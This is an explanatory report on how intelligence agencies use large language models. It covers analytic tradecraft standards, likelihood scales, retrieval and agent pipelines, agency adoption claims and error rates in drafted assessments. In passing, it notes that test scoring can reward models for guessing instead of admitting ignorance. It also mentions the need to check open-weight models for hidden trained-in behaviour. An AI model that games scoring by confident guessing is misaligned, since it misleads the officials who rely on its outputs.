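# Generative AI in military and intelligence analysis, with humans making the decisions

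## What intelligence analysts produce and what a language model can do

Intelligence analysts turn information about foreign governments, armed groups and other subjects into written judgments for officials who must act on them. In the past few years, intelligence agencies and defence departments have started using large language models (LLMs) in this work. An LLM is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. Agencies use LLMs to search and summarise reporting, draft assessments and, in some cases, estimate how likely events are or rank military options. Officials maintain that people still make the decisions.

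*AI and Expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret for them because they cannot sit in on another government's deliberations or inspect its missiles. An analyst who gives some of the reading or writing to an LLM delegates a second time, and the official who receives the result is one step further from the evidence.

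### From a question to finished intelligence

A senior official at the US Department of Defense might ask whether country A will attack country B within 90 days. The Intelligence Community's *How The IC Works*, a public guide to the 18 US intelligence organisations, divides the work of answering such a question into six steps: planning, collection, processing, analysis, dissemination and evaluation.

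In planning, policymakers set priorities and work out with coordinators what they need to know. Someone also has to settle what the question means. For example, an "attack" could be a border raid, a missile strike or a full invasion, and a good answer about one may be useless for another.

The next stage is collection. Satellites photograph armoured vehicles arriving by rail near the border, and a listening station intercepts an order for medical supplies. A case officer, whose job is to recruit and run secret sources, meets an official from A's defence ministry, while other staff read A's newspapers and social media. All of this is raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly. In the processing stage, specialists make it usable by decoding and translating the intercepts, preparing the imagery, and writing up the official's account so that a reader who was not at the meeting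 can follow it.

The analyst then does all-source analysis, which means using every kind of intelligence together to judge the question. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the historian and CIA officer Sherman Kent, distinguishes three kinds of statement that can result. The first is close to fact, such as that a photographed airfield has a 10,000-foot runway, which is as near to fact as intelligence gets. The second is a judgment about something knowable, such as that the airfield is military, which Kent thought was about 90% likely on the evidence. The third is a judgment about something that may be impossible to know, such as whether the airfield's owners will lengthen the runway, because they may not have decided. The question about A and B involves all three. The presence of the vehicles at the border is close to fact. Whether their crews are on exercise or preparing for war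 is knowable, though A is hiding it. If A's leader has not decided, the answer cannot yet be known, even from A's secret documents.

Other people then review the draft. In Kent's day, a central office drafted each national estimate from the agencies' contributions, about twenty experts worked on it, and a committee of agency representatives made the final revisions. There isn't time to do all of this for a short item on a fast-moving crisis. An assessment that has been written, reviewed and sent to a decision-maker is finished intelligence, as opposed to a raw report. The best-known example is the President's Daily Brief. The reader's follow-up questions start the cycle again, and the products are evaluated throughout.

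The Intelligence Community states that it makes no policy recommendations. In an assessment, analysts can tell an official how likely an attack is and what it would mean for the United States, but not whether to send ships. Software that ranks military options produces recommendations, even when it draws on the same reports.

### The standards of Directive 203

US analysts work under written tradecraft standards, the rules for sourcing, uncertainty, alternatives and logic that an analytic product must meet. Gerald McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces them to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress passed a law in 2004 demanding better analytic practice. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, turned that demand into Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and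 revised it substantially in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysis must be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It must also meet nine tradecraft standards, under which an analyst has to:

1. describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in major judgments;
3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from assumptions and judgments;
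4. analyse alternatives;
5. show relevance to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how a judgment has changed from earlier ones, or why it has not;
8. make accurate judgments;
9. use visual information where it helps.

In the assessment of A and B, the analyst would have to disclose that the ministry official heard about the plan second-hand. If the judgment rests on an assumption that A will not move before its reservists arrive, the text should state that assumption and explain what follows if it is wrong. Accuracy is the hardest standard to check. A reviewer can check the sourcing on the day the draft arrives, but has to wait 90 days to learn whether A attacked, and even then one outcome cannot show whether a 30% estimate was good. Under the directive, analysts should still not avoid hard judgments to reduce their risk of being wrong, and they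 should be clear about the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect.

The directive prescribes a seven-step scale for likelihood, the stated probability that an event will happen or a claim is true. Each step has two permitted wordings.

| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
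| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI prefers neither set of terms, but it strongly encourages analysts to use only one, and a product that mixes them must include a disclaimer. The terms cover probability ranges of very different widths. An "unlikely" attack can have a probability of 20% or 44%, and a defence planner might well want to treat those differently. Kent had already described this problem in a footnote, where he wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would probably give the reader a more negative impression than the writer intended.

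### How the scale arose

Kent's interest in the matter began with a national estimate of March 1951, which judged that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65/35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed the wording with him what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

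Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched phrases to odds. A first attempt covered 11 phrases and drew finer distinctions than the evidence could support. The version Kent published started from the numbers and had five steps: almost certain (93%, give or take about 6), probable (75%, give or take 12), chances about even (50%, give or take 10), probably not (30%, give or take 10) and almost certainly not (7%, give or take 5). It leaves gaps, such as between 12% and 20%, which the steps of Directive 203 fill. Kent wanted to reserve "possible", with no adjective, for important things to which nobody could attach odds. Some colleagues, whom he called the poets, objected that he was giving language false precision. David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which accompanied Kent's essay, reported a survey in which respondents generally agreed on "probable"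 and its equivalents but disagreed widely about other expressions.

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) went further and printed percentages. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) reconstructs the trial from declassified records. In selected products, analysts gave the probability that a judgment was valid as a percentage and their confidence in the source material as a letter, A, B or C. DIA asked 750 readers for their opinion and 128 replied. Most of them favoured the percentages, but few cared for the letters. Since only about one in six readers replied, the result may reflect the views of keen readers more than typical ones. In July DIA adopted percentages for all major judgments in one of its main product lines and dropped the letters.

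The practice lasted until at least August 1977 and probably about two years more. Marchio thinks one of the main reasons it ended was that the officials who had pushed for it left. Some also worried that a figure such as 70% would make an analyst's hunch look like a measurement, and a former DIA analyst told Marchio that the agency had never consistently tracked whether its judgments came true. Without such a record, nobody could tell whether events given a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. Directive 203 is a compromise between Kent's two camps, in which analysts use words in the text and the directive publishes the percentages those words stand for.

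### Likelihood and confidence

DIA's unpopular letters stood for analytic confidence, which is how well sources and reasoning support a judgment. The percentages could not express this because they measured likelihood, which is distinct from confidence. Two analysts might both put the chance of an attack by A at 50%. One has a well-placed source, backed by intercepts, reporting that A's leader is torn. The other has almost no information and sees no reason to lean either way. A good new report should change the first analyst's estimate only a little, but it could move the second's to 10% or 90%. An official deciding whether to wait a week for more collection would want to know which analyst wrote the assessment.

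Directive 203 bars an analyst from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. A correct version might read: "A probably will not attack B within 90 days. We have low confidence in this judgment because our only source in the ministry has stopped reporting." The National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates, defines the confidence levels (reproduced in Marchio). High confidence generally rests on high-quality information or on a question that permits a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not corroborated enough, and low confidence means it is questionable or fragmentary.

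Likelihood and confidence are distinct measures, but they are not independent. A paper of about 2019 from the National Intelligence University, which ODNI released in 2024, illustrates this with two invented countries. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia and that confidence in this is moderate, but not that Sylvania almost certainly will invade and that confidence is low, because evidence too weak for confidence is also too weak for 95%. The same paper reports that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". This makes assigning confidence levels an unpromising task for a language model. It can put the phrase "moderate confidence" in the right place, but the reader still has to find out what, if anything, supports it.

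### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how probable each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software picks a token, usually one of the more probable, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation to produce a paragraph one token at a time. Developers set the model's billions of internal numbers by having it predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusting the numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. Further training, on answers that people preferred and on problems with checkable solutions, makes the model follow instructions and work through a problem in writing before it answers.

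That procedure does not look anything up. When a model is asked for the capital of France, the probable continuation is also the true one, because the training text repeats it so often. When it is asked which brigade moved to a small border town last Tuesday, it can produce a number that has the right form but belongs to no brigade there. This is a hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or that the model's sources do not support. Training can encourage hallucination. If a test gives no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, a model can score better by guessing. In intelligence work, small errors may be worse than spectacular ones. For example, a source may have heard that officers were discussing an operation, and the model may write in its summary that the officers are planning it.

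An LLM's internal probabilities describe how well a word fits the text, not how likely an event is. Only a record of its forecasts can show whether the attacks it calls "likely" happen 55–80% of the time.

Retrieval gives a model information that was not in its training data, such as last night's intercepts. In a common design, software splits the stored documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the prompt. The model then answers from those passages, ideally with a citation for each claim. This makes the model less likely to invent facts and lets the analyst check its answer. But the model cannot use a report that the search missed, and it can still misread one that the search found. For example, three reports that all trace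 back to the same person may look like three independent confirmations.

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools such as search or databases. The model writes a request in a set format, and other software executes it and adds the result to the prompt for the next step. An agent asked about A and B might search for rail movements, find a gap in the dates, query an imagery database to fill it, and then draft a page. It can cover far more material than a single question and answer. But later steps build on any mistake in an earlier one, and the reviewer has more steps to check.

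Older military AI was mostly built for tasks other than writing, such as labelling objects in imagery. A computer-vision system that does this learns from pictures that people have marked up, and it outputs a box around part of the image, a label from a fixed list and a score. It may mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher, but it does not write an explanation of why the launcher is there. Testers can count its errors on images whose contents are known, which is much harder to do for a page of argument. Many current LLMs also accept images, so one product may now both label objects and write analysis. The distinction is still useful when an official announces that a unit "uses AI", because the phrase could refer to either function.

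### Which parts of the work are language tasks

Much of the work of getting from a question to an assessment is reading and writing. Analysts translate intercepts, find the relevant reports among thousands, summarise them, list rival explanations for the vehicles at the border, write a draft, and check its wording against the likelihood scale. An LLM can attempt all of these tasks because they take text as input and produce text as output.

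Doing these tasks to the required standard is harder than attempting them. McMahon, a senior US government analyst writing in a personal capacity, set out what a generative tool would need to do to meet just two of the nine standards, which cover separating evidence from judgment and considering alternatives. It must cite documents so that the analyst can recreate the finding, and mark which words come directly from them. It must also be able to report events without characterising them. In McMahon's example, a surveillance team records that a suspect ran stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarises this as driving "evasively" has added a judgment to the facts. The tool must also show why each alternative explanation is weaker than the main one. McMahon thought that tools might well be able to do all this, but reported no trial of one.

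Other parts of the work depend on access. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan (2026) argues that however much AI improves collection and analysis, only human sources will be able to obtain some information. His examples are foreign leaders' intentions and material on computers cut off from any network. Mulligan is a former CIA case officer defending his old profession, which calls for some caution, but his argument on this point is hard to fault. If A's leader has confided in two people, the agencies will not learn what was said by running a model over every document they hold.

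Source handling is less clear-cut. Someone has to decide whether the ministry official is truthful and has the access he claims. Mulligan warns that LLMs make this harder, because a dishonest source can feed a model names, organisation charts and his own past reports and get back plausible new "intelligence" to sell. A hostile state could also hide its real telephone calls among ten times as many fake ones. Interception alone would not reveal which were real, though a person on the inside might know. Yet Mulligan also wants agencies to use AI to vet their agents, and cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, while expecting it to do worse in the field. A machine may therefore contribute evidence about a source, but its reliability is uncertain, and a case officer and an analyst still have to weigh it.

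The nine standards apply to every analytic product, whoever or whatever drafted it, but the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology in analysis. McMahon proposed adding a rule that analysts who use generative AI must rely on their own independent judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. Officials often promise something similar, a "human in the loop", but that phrase has several meanings. McMahon's rule is at least testable, since a supervisor can ask the analyst to defend the 30% without the tool at hand. But, as McMahon acknowledges, the analyst may not know that an AI tool had already sorted and filtered the reports before they arrived.

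## Which agencies use generative AI, and for what

US intelligence agencies have publicly confirmed that they use AI to sort, translate and summarise material. They have disclosed much less about using it to draft assessments, which the CIA describes mostly as a plan for the next few years. Nearly all of this information comes from speeches, often at technology conferences where the speaker also wants to attract suppliers. Officials rarely say whether "AI" means an LLM or older software.

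Evidence that an agency uses generative AI for a particular task can be an official statement, a press report or an inference. Officials speaking on the record should know the facts, though they may want their agency to look modern. A press report may rely on unnamed sources whose reliability readers cannot judge. Outsiders infer uses from what the tools can do and how comparable agencies use them.

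| Task | Main public claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and triage | The CIA sorts incoming material with AI; the National Security Agency (NSA) wants to sort far more | In use at the CIA, growing at the NSA | Official statements |
| Translation and transcription | The CIA processes foreign-language material | In use | Official statements |
| Summary | A CIA tool summarises public information for analysts in all 18 agencies | In use | Official statements |
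| Drafting | The CIA generated one report; AI assistants will draft key judgments | One case, otherwise planned | Official statement; press accounts differ on the human role |
| Checking drafts against tradecraft standards | The CIA's assistants will do this | Planned | Official statement |
| Forecasting | A contractor predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine for a US client | Unconfirmed | Company claim in the press |

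### The CIA's tools and plans

The CIA's best-documented generative tool, Osiris, works on public and commercially available information. It writes annotated summaries and answers follow-up questions, and thousands of analysts across the US agencies were using it by May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). Jennifer Ewbank, a former head of the CIA's digital directorate, wrote in a paper for the Aspen Institute (2024) that the agency also used AI for translation, transcription and "content triage", or deciding what an analyst should read first. Lakshmi Raman, then the CIA's director of AI innovation, had named triage and the collection of public information as major uses in June 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Leaning on AI for Data Triage, Open Source Collection*.

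Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave a fuller account on 9 April 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology and national security. He said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. That figure is hard to interpret. According to Politico's story on the speech, reposted by Simple News Channel (2026), the CIA had "tested" 300 projects, including translation and the processing of large datasets. Ellis did not say how many projects involved LLMs or how many continued after testing.

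Ellis said that within a couple of years every CIA analytic platform would have "AI coworkers", a classified form of generative AI. They would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts against tradecraft standards, test conclusions and flag trends for people to examine. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he added. That is hard to reconcile with having AI draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and may be all a busy official reads. An analyst can reject the model's draft, but would still be starting from it. Comparing a draft against the standards is a more limited task. Software can detect that a draft mixes two sets of likelihood terms without assessing whether country A will attack country B.

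Ellis also predicted that within a decade the CIA would treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" and that officers would manage teams of agents. Four months earlier, *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), published in the CIA's journal, described one way this might develop, in three phases. At first AI automates repetitive work while officers verify its output. It then becomes a collaborator that helps develop hypotheses. In the last phase it monitors world events and "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries, while people concentrate on oversight and final decisions.

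Grunspan and colleagues, a retired CIA officer and two of the agency's strategists, were giving their own views, and their essay describes an untested proposal. Some of it fits poorly with existing practice. In the second phase, for instance, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps", but Directive 203 would require an analyst to label such data as an assumption, however plausible it looked.

In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, CIA Director John Ratcliffe (2026) said on 30 June that the agency would not "make perfect the enemy of good" and would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". He said it could not wait for a risk-free approach because none existed. He also said that good intelligence requires judgment and that "only people can decide which path to follow". He did not explain what makes a risk smart. Course correction works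 well enough for a translation tool, whose mistakes a linguist can find by sampling, but it is a weaker safeguard for a warning of war, because the correction may come only after the war has started or failed to start.

### The CIA's first AI-generated report

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The claim became stronger as outlets repeated it. Defense One reported only that AI had generated the report. Politico called it the agency's "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, summarising Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described a report written "without human involvement", but said further down that it "may be" the first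 of its kind.

None of the four quoted Ellis's own words about the report. Politico's "autonomous" may reflect something he said, but "without human involvement" looks like a journalist's reading of that word. An officer could have chosen the subject and approved the text even if an autonomous system searched for the material and wrote every sentence. Government Executive (2026) wrote that humans would still be "looped into the process", but this referred to the future coworkers. The best-supported claim is therefore only that AI generated a report. The public does not know its subject, who checked it or whether any policymaker received it.

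The report may not have been an assessment. LegalTech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026), a blog post by a technologist who heard the speech, called it a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, the branch that recruits and runs human sources. That branch mostly produces raw reports, so if the post is right, a model may have written up what a source said rather than judged what a foreign government will do. However, the post misstates a doubling of the CIA's reporting on foreign technology as a "200% increase", and no other account mentions the directorate.

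The CIA was probably not the first US agency to do this. In June 2025, ten months before Ellis spoke, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in plainer terms that NGA was already sending out products that "no human hands" had touched, Breaking Defense reported. NGA analyses satellite and aerial imagery and has long used computer vision to label objects in it. The products Whitworth described followed a standard template and may have needed little of the argument found in a CIA assessment.

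### Other US intelligence agencies

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and electronic signals, and its officials talk about AI mainly as a way to find the few intercepts that matter. In September 2026 David Imbordino, head of its cybersecurity directorate, said the agency was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. He expected AI to help analysts evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks. His remarks are official, but they mostly describe what the NSA hopes to do.

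The same month, the NSA was preparing to create five mission centres in a reorganisation it expected to start in October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*. Former NSA director Paul Nakasone thought the change was probably needed, but said its success would depend on execution and on a workforce facing many retirements, as Otto (2026) reported in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'*. A new centre is evidence of priorities and budgets, but it doesn't show which tools analysts have.

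The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is also changing to adopt AI faster, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). Its best-known success predates the boom in generative AI. In 2019 the contractor Rhombus Power searched unclassified data for people and companies in the illicit Chinese fentanyl trade. It found twice as many companies and 400% more people than human analysts working alone. "You wouldn't be able to do that without artificial intelligence," Brian Drake, then DIA's director of AI, said in a story carried by Fortune. Software can search more widely than people can, but these counts do not show how many of the names were correct.

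The forecasting claim in the table comes from the same contractor, Rhombus Power. The company says it used generative AI to forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months in advance, with 80% certainty. The work was for another US government client. To judge the method, a reader would also need the company's other forecasts, including any wars it predicted that did not happen.

### The Defense Department's general-purpose chatbots

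In the US Department of Defense, far more people use generative AI for routine work than for intelligence analysis. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for the department's unclassified network. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Its first model was Google's Gemini, and the department later announced agreements to add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. Staff can use GenAI.mil for unclassified work, including work with sensitive documents that the government does not release.

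In February 2026, two months after the launch, the department put the number of unique users at 1.1 million. That figure counts one-time and daily users alike, and does not show how many used the site for analysis, such as summarising foreign military writings, rather than for office tasks such as rewording a performance review. It does mean that many officers who receive intelligence now have their own chatbot, and could ask it to reduce an unclassified assessment to three bullet points. The analyst who chose the assessment's wording would have no control over what the summary kept.

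### Why classified networks limit the choice of model

A commercial chatbot normally runs on its developer's servers, and users send it prompts over the internet. An analyst cannot send a secret intercept that way. The US government keeps secret and top-secret material on separate networks without an ordinary internet connection, so a model can work on that material only if someone installs a copy on those networks. The developer has to agree, the government needs a secure data centre with enough specialised chips, and staff with security clearances have to maintain the system. Each classification level needs its own installation.

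Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in an isolated top-secret cloud in May 2024, more than a year after the model's public release. It told Bloomberg that the project had taken 18 months. The model could read files but did not learn from them. If it had, secrets in one analyst's question might have appeared in an answer to someone without permission to see them. Retrieval raises the same problem, because analysts on the same network may have access to different reports, so the search must respect each person's permissions.

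Installed models can fall behind quickly. In June 2024 Amazon's cloud division announced that it would make two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, available to US intelligence agencies. The announcement was one of several covered in GovCIO Media's *CIA, Army Tech Leaders Cite Speed, Safety in AI Priorities*. Six days earlier, Anthropic had released the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public. Government purchasing used to cause far longer delays. Ratcliffe said that buying a new technology for the whole CIA had taken up to 24 months, and the security assessment at least nine more, by which time the technology was out of date. The CIA now aims to complete most acquisitions within six months and made nearly 400 in half a year. Ratcliffe gave no new figure for the security assessment.

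A short list of approved models also gives each supplier a good deal of power. Ellis wanted the CIA to buy from several vendors so that "the whims of a single company" could not restrict it, an apparent reference to Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department over limits on military use. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that President Trump's 2026 memo on AI in national security also called on agencies to use a variety of providers. NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August that his agency wanted access to a wide range of models. Having several vendors protects an agency if one withdraws, but it also means more systems to test, and an instruction that works well with one model may work badly with another.

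Open-weight models avoid part of the problem. Their developers publish the internal numbers that make up the model, so an agency can install a copy without asking the developer. The agency still needs the chips and has to check that nobody trained hidden behaviour into the model.

### Other countries

Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at several Chinese institutions, including the military's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to build ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions and intelligence tasks. The researchers described ChatBIT in a published paper, which is good evidence that it existed, but it is not known whether any unit used it. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to take back a model that anyone could download. Recorded Future, a US threat-intelligence company, inferred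 in 2025 from patents, papers and procurement records that the Chinese military had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work.

*The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported in March 2025 that Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, had built an LLM from a vast collection of intercepted Palestinian communications. Their sources included former security officials, and a former intelligence technologist had spoken about the project at a public conference. The unit wanted a model that understood the spoken dialects in its intercepts, since commercial models had learned mostly from standard written Arabic. Access to text that no company can obtain is a plausible reason for a large surveillance agency to train its own model. Training was still under way in the second half of 2024, and the journalists did not establish whether the model had entered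 service.

NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System, the US military's platform for combining intelligence data and planning strikes, in March 2025. The alliance's announcement listed LLMs among the system's applications and combining intelligence among its purposes. It describes what the software can do but reveals little about how often staff use the LLMs.

The most direct official statement about Britain came in September 2024, when Richard Moore, then head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, and William Burns, then director of the CIA, wrote in the *Financial Times* that their services were using generative AI to summarise, generate ideas and find key information "in a sea of data". *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by the campaign group Privacy International in November 2026, gives a longer list of uses for the UK agencies, including translation, sentiment analysis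 and profiling. The group says it had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practice and from what the tools can do. AI profiling by the UK agencies therefore remains a reasonable suspicion, unlike summarising and searching, which have been officially confirmed.

### The case for adoption and the evidence of benefit

Officials who argue for generative AI usually start with the volume of data. "Volume has always been a problem," Imbordino said, and US agencies feared in 2024 that the growth of sensor data would overwhelm them, Fortune reported. Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard argued in 2025 that commercial tools would let collectors and analysts concentrate on "the things that only they can do", according to ODNI's *DNI Transcript at AWS Summit*. The volume of data is a strong argument for using AI in triage and translation, because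 even a mediocre search tool may find something useful in intercepts that nobody would otherwise read. It is a weaker argument for drafting, since having too many raw reports is no reason to let a model write the conclusions.

Officials also point to rivals. Raman cited public reporting that China had one million AI workers by 2022 and Russia had about 270,000 by 2023. Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to "digital nuclear weapons". These comparisons give agencies a reason to study AI and defend against it, but they are not evidence that a Chinese analyst with an LLM produces better assessments than one without. Adopting the tools before a rival does is no advantage if they mislead their users.

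There is little independent evidence that generative AI helps these agencies. CIO Dive reported that Rajiv Gupta, head of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, spoke of "a 10x, 20x, 100x type of improvement" in cybersecurity work, but he gave no data. A convincing trial would give two groups of analysts the same questions and reports, let only one group use the tool, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which group produced them. None of the officials quoted here cited such a trial.

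The closest public evidence comes from ordinary government offices. In late 2024 the UK government gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants, who estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. Staff in the Department for Business and Trade's own trial also reported saving time on written work, but the department's evaluators did not find robust evidence that it had become more productive.

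## How a model turns raw reports into a draft assessment

The CIA has not published the design of the "AI coworkers" it plans to give its analysts. The closest public description is in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal, *The Next Wave*. In it, the NSA and its partners describe two prototypes that work from large collections of documents. A system asked whether country A will attack country B within 90 days would probably go through the eight steps below.

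| Step | What can go wrong | Could a reader of the draft notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest and translate | A mistranslation turns a possibility into a plan | Only by checking the original language |
| Split and index | A caveat lands in a different passage from its claim | Only by opening the whole report |
| Retrieve | The search misses a relevant report | Hardly ever |
| Filter by access rights | The filter removes too much or too little | A leak sometimes, an omission hardly ever |
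| Draft | A sentence goes further than its source | Yes, by comparing the two |
| Attach citations | The cited report exists but does not support the claim | Yes, by opening the report |
| Check against tradecraft standards | A well-worded but unsupported judgment passes | Sometimes |
| Hand over to the analyst | The text arrives without a record of the searches | Yes, but not what the record would have shown |

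### Preparing the reports

Software first transcribes audio, reads scanned pages and translates the text. Mistakes here are hard to find later because every other step works from the translation. Suppose an officer in A says on the telephone that his brigade "may have to move", and the software translates this as "has to move". The draft can quote the translation exactly, cite it correctly and still be wrong. If the system keeps each translation linked to the original, a linguist can at least check the few sentences on which the judgment depends.

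The software then splits each report into passages short enough to search. NSA researchers took part in a 2024 evaluation by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that split almost 11 million web pages into 113.5 million segments. Each segment had ten sentences and shared five of them with the next. The overlap makes a split less likely to separate neighbouring sentences, but it does not connect a caveat at the top of a long report to claims much further down. If a note that the source heard everything second-hand is on page one and the claim is on page three, a search may return the claim without the note. Developers can reduce this risk by copying the description of the source into every passage.

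### Finding the relevant passages

In a similarity search, the software compares the list of numbers for the question with the list for each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + …) / (|q| × |p|)

Here |q| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the question's list, which is the list's length if it is drawn as an arrow, and |p| is the same for the passage. With only two numbers per list, a question at (3, 4) and a passage at (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. A passage at (4, −3) scores 0 against the same question. Real lists have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

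This lets a search for "tanks on trains" find a passage about "armour arriving by rail", although the two share no important word. But a relevant passage can still score low if its wording suggests a different subject. A report that A's officers expect "a wedding on Thursday" probably will, even if "wedding" is their word for the attack. Keyword search, which counts matching words and gives rare ones more weight, is often better for names and unit numbers, so many systems combine both methods. A second model may then re-rank the results.

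The Next Wave compared keyword search with similarity search on 120 complex questions. For each question, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote one summary from the top 20 passages of each search. A model then judged which summary was better. The judge tended to prefer whichever summary came first, so the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed, and counted a win only if the same summary was chosen both times. When GPT-4o was the judge, similarity search won 56 times and keyword search 22 times, with 42 ties.

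Their question-answering prototype did well when one document contained the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver. It had trouble listing every item of a kind, such as all the products mentioned in a large set of documents. It could also miss connections between documents. If one batch links person A to person B and another links B to person C, a model that reads the batches separately may never link A to C. Newer models can read far more text at once, and agents can run follow-up searches. Both should help, but an agency's files will still exceed what fits in a prompt.

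An assessment of A's intentions needs all the important evidence, so omissions matter a great deal. Suppose the files hold 12 relevant reports and the search finds each with probability 0.9. On average it misses 1.2 of them, and if the misses are independent, the chance that it finds all 12 is 0.9¹², or about 28%. In practice, the search may well miss several reports together because they use the same code word or come from the same noisy telephone line. This raises the chance of finding all 12, because the misses are concentrated in fewer searches, but when a search does miss reports, the analyst may lose a whole line of evidence.

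A draft based on 11 reports looks as finished as one based on 12. Repeated searches can give some idea of what is missing. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves a limit on how many relevant reports one more search agent would add on average, provided the agents are interchangeable. If four agents search the files and eight relevant reports each turn up in only one agent's results, a fifth agent should add no more than two on average (eight divided by four). That limit doesn't cover reports that all such agents would miss, like the one about the wedding. To estimate how many of those exist, somebody has to read a sample of what the searches did not return.

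The search must also leave out reports the analyst isn't allowed to see. *Intelligence Community Directives*, a list on the website of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), includes guidance on access based on a person's attributes and on originator control, which gives the agency that produced a report a say over who else receives it. If the software picks the best 20 passages and then removes 15 that the analyst isn't allowed to see, the model has to draft from five, even if other permitted passages ranked just below the cut-off. Filtering before ranking avoids this. Two analysts with different permissions can still ask the same question and get different drafts, and neither can tell why. If the filter misses a restricted report, information from it can get into the draft, which a reader may notice if the citation carries the report's security marking.

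### Errors in the draft

The model now writes the draft from the passages and its instructions. If each sentence has a 2% chance of containing an error, a 60-sentence draft has about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of containing none. This again assumes that errors are independent, but real errors can cluster, for example when a model misreads one date and uses it in six sentences. If only one of the 60 sentences is wrong, a reviewer who checks ten at random has only a one-in-six chance of picking it.

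The 2% figure is only an illustration. Error rates depend on the model, the material and the definition of an error, and a draft can fail badly even when nearly every sentence is faithful to its source. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) compared 261 situation reports by two DeepSeek models with 121 by humanitarian organisations, covering five disasters. The models worked from samples of up to 400 social media posts a day. Four other models judged whether each report covered 15 kinds of information, such as casualties and funding. On Cyclone Idai, one judge gave the best set of model-written reports 0.827 out of 1 and the professional reports 0.821, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other three judges scored the professional reports higher.

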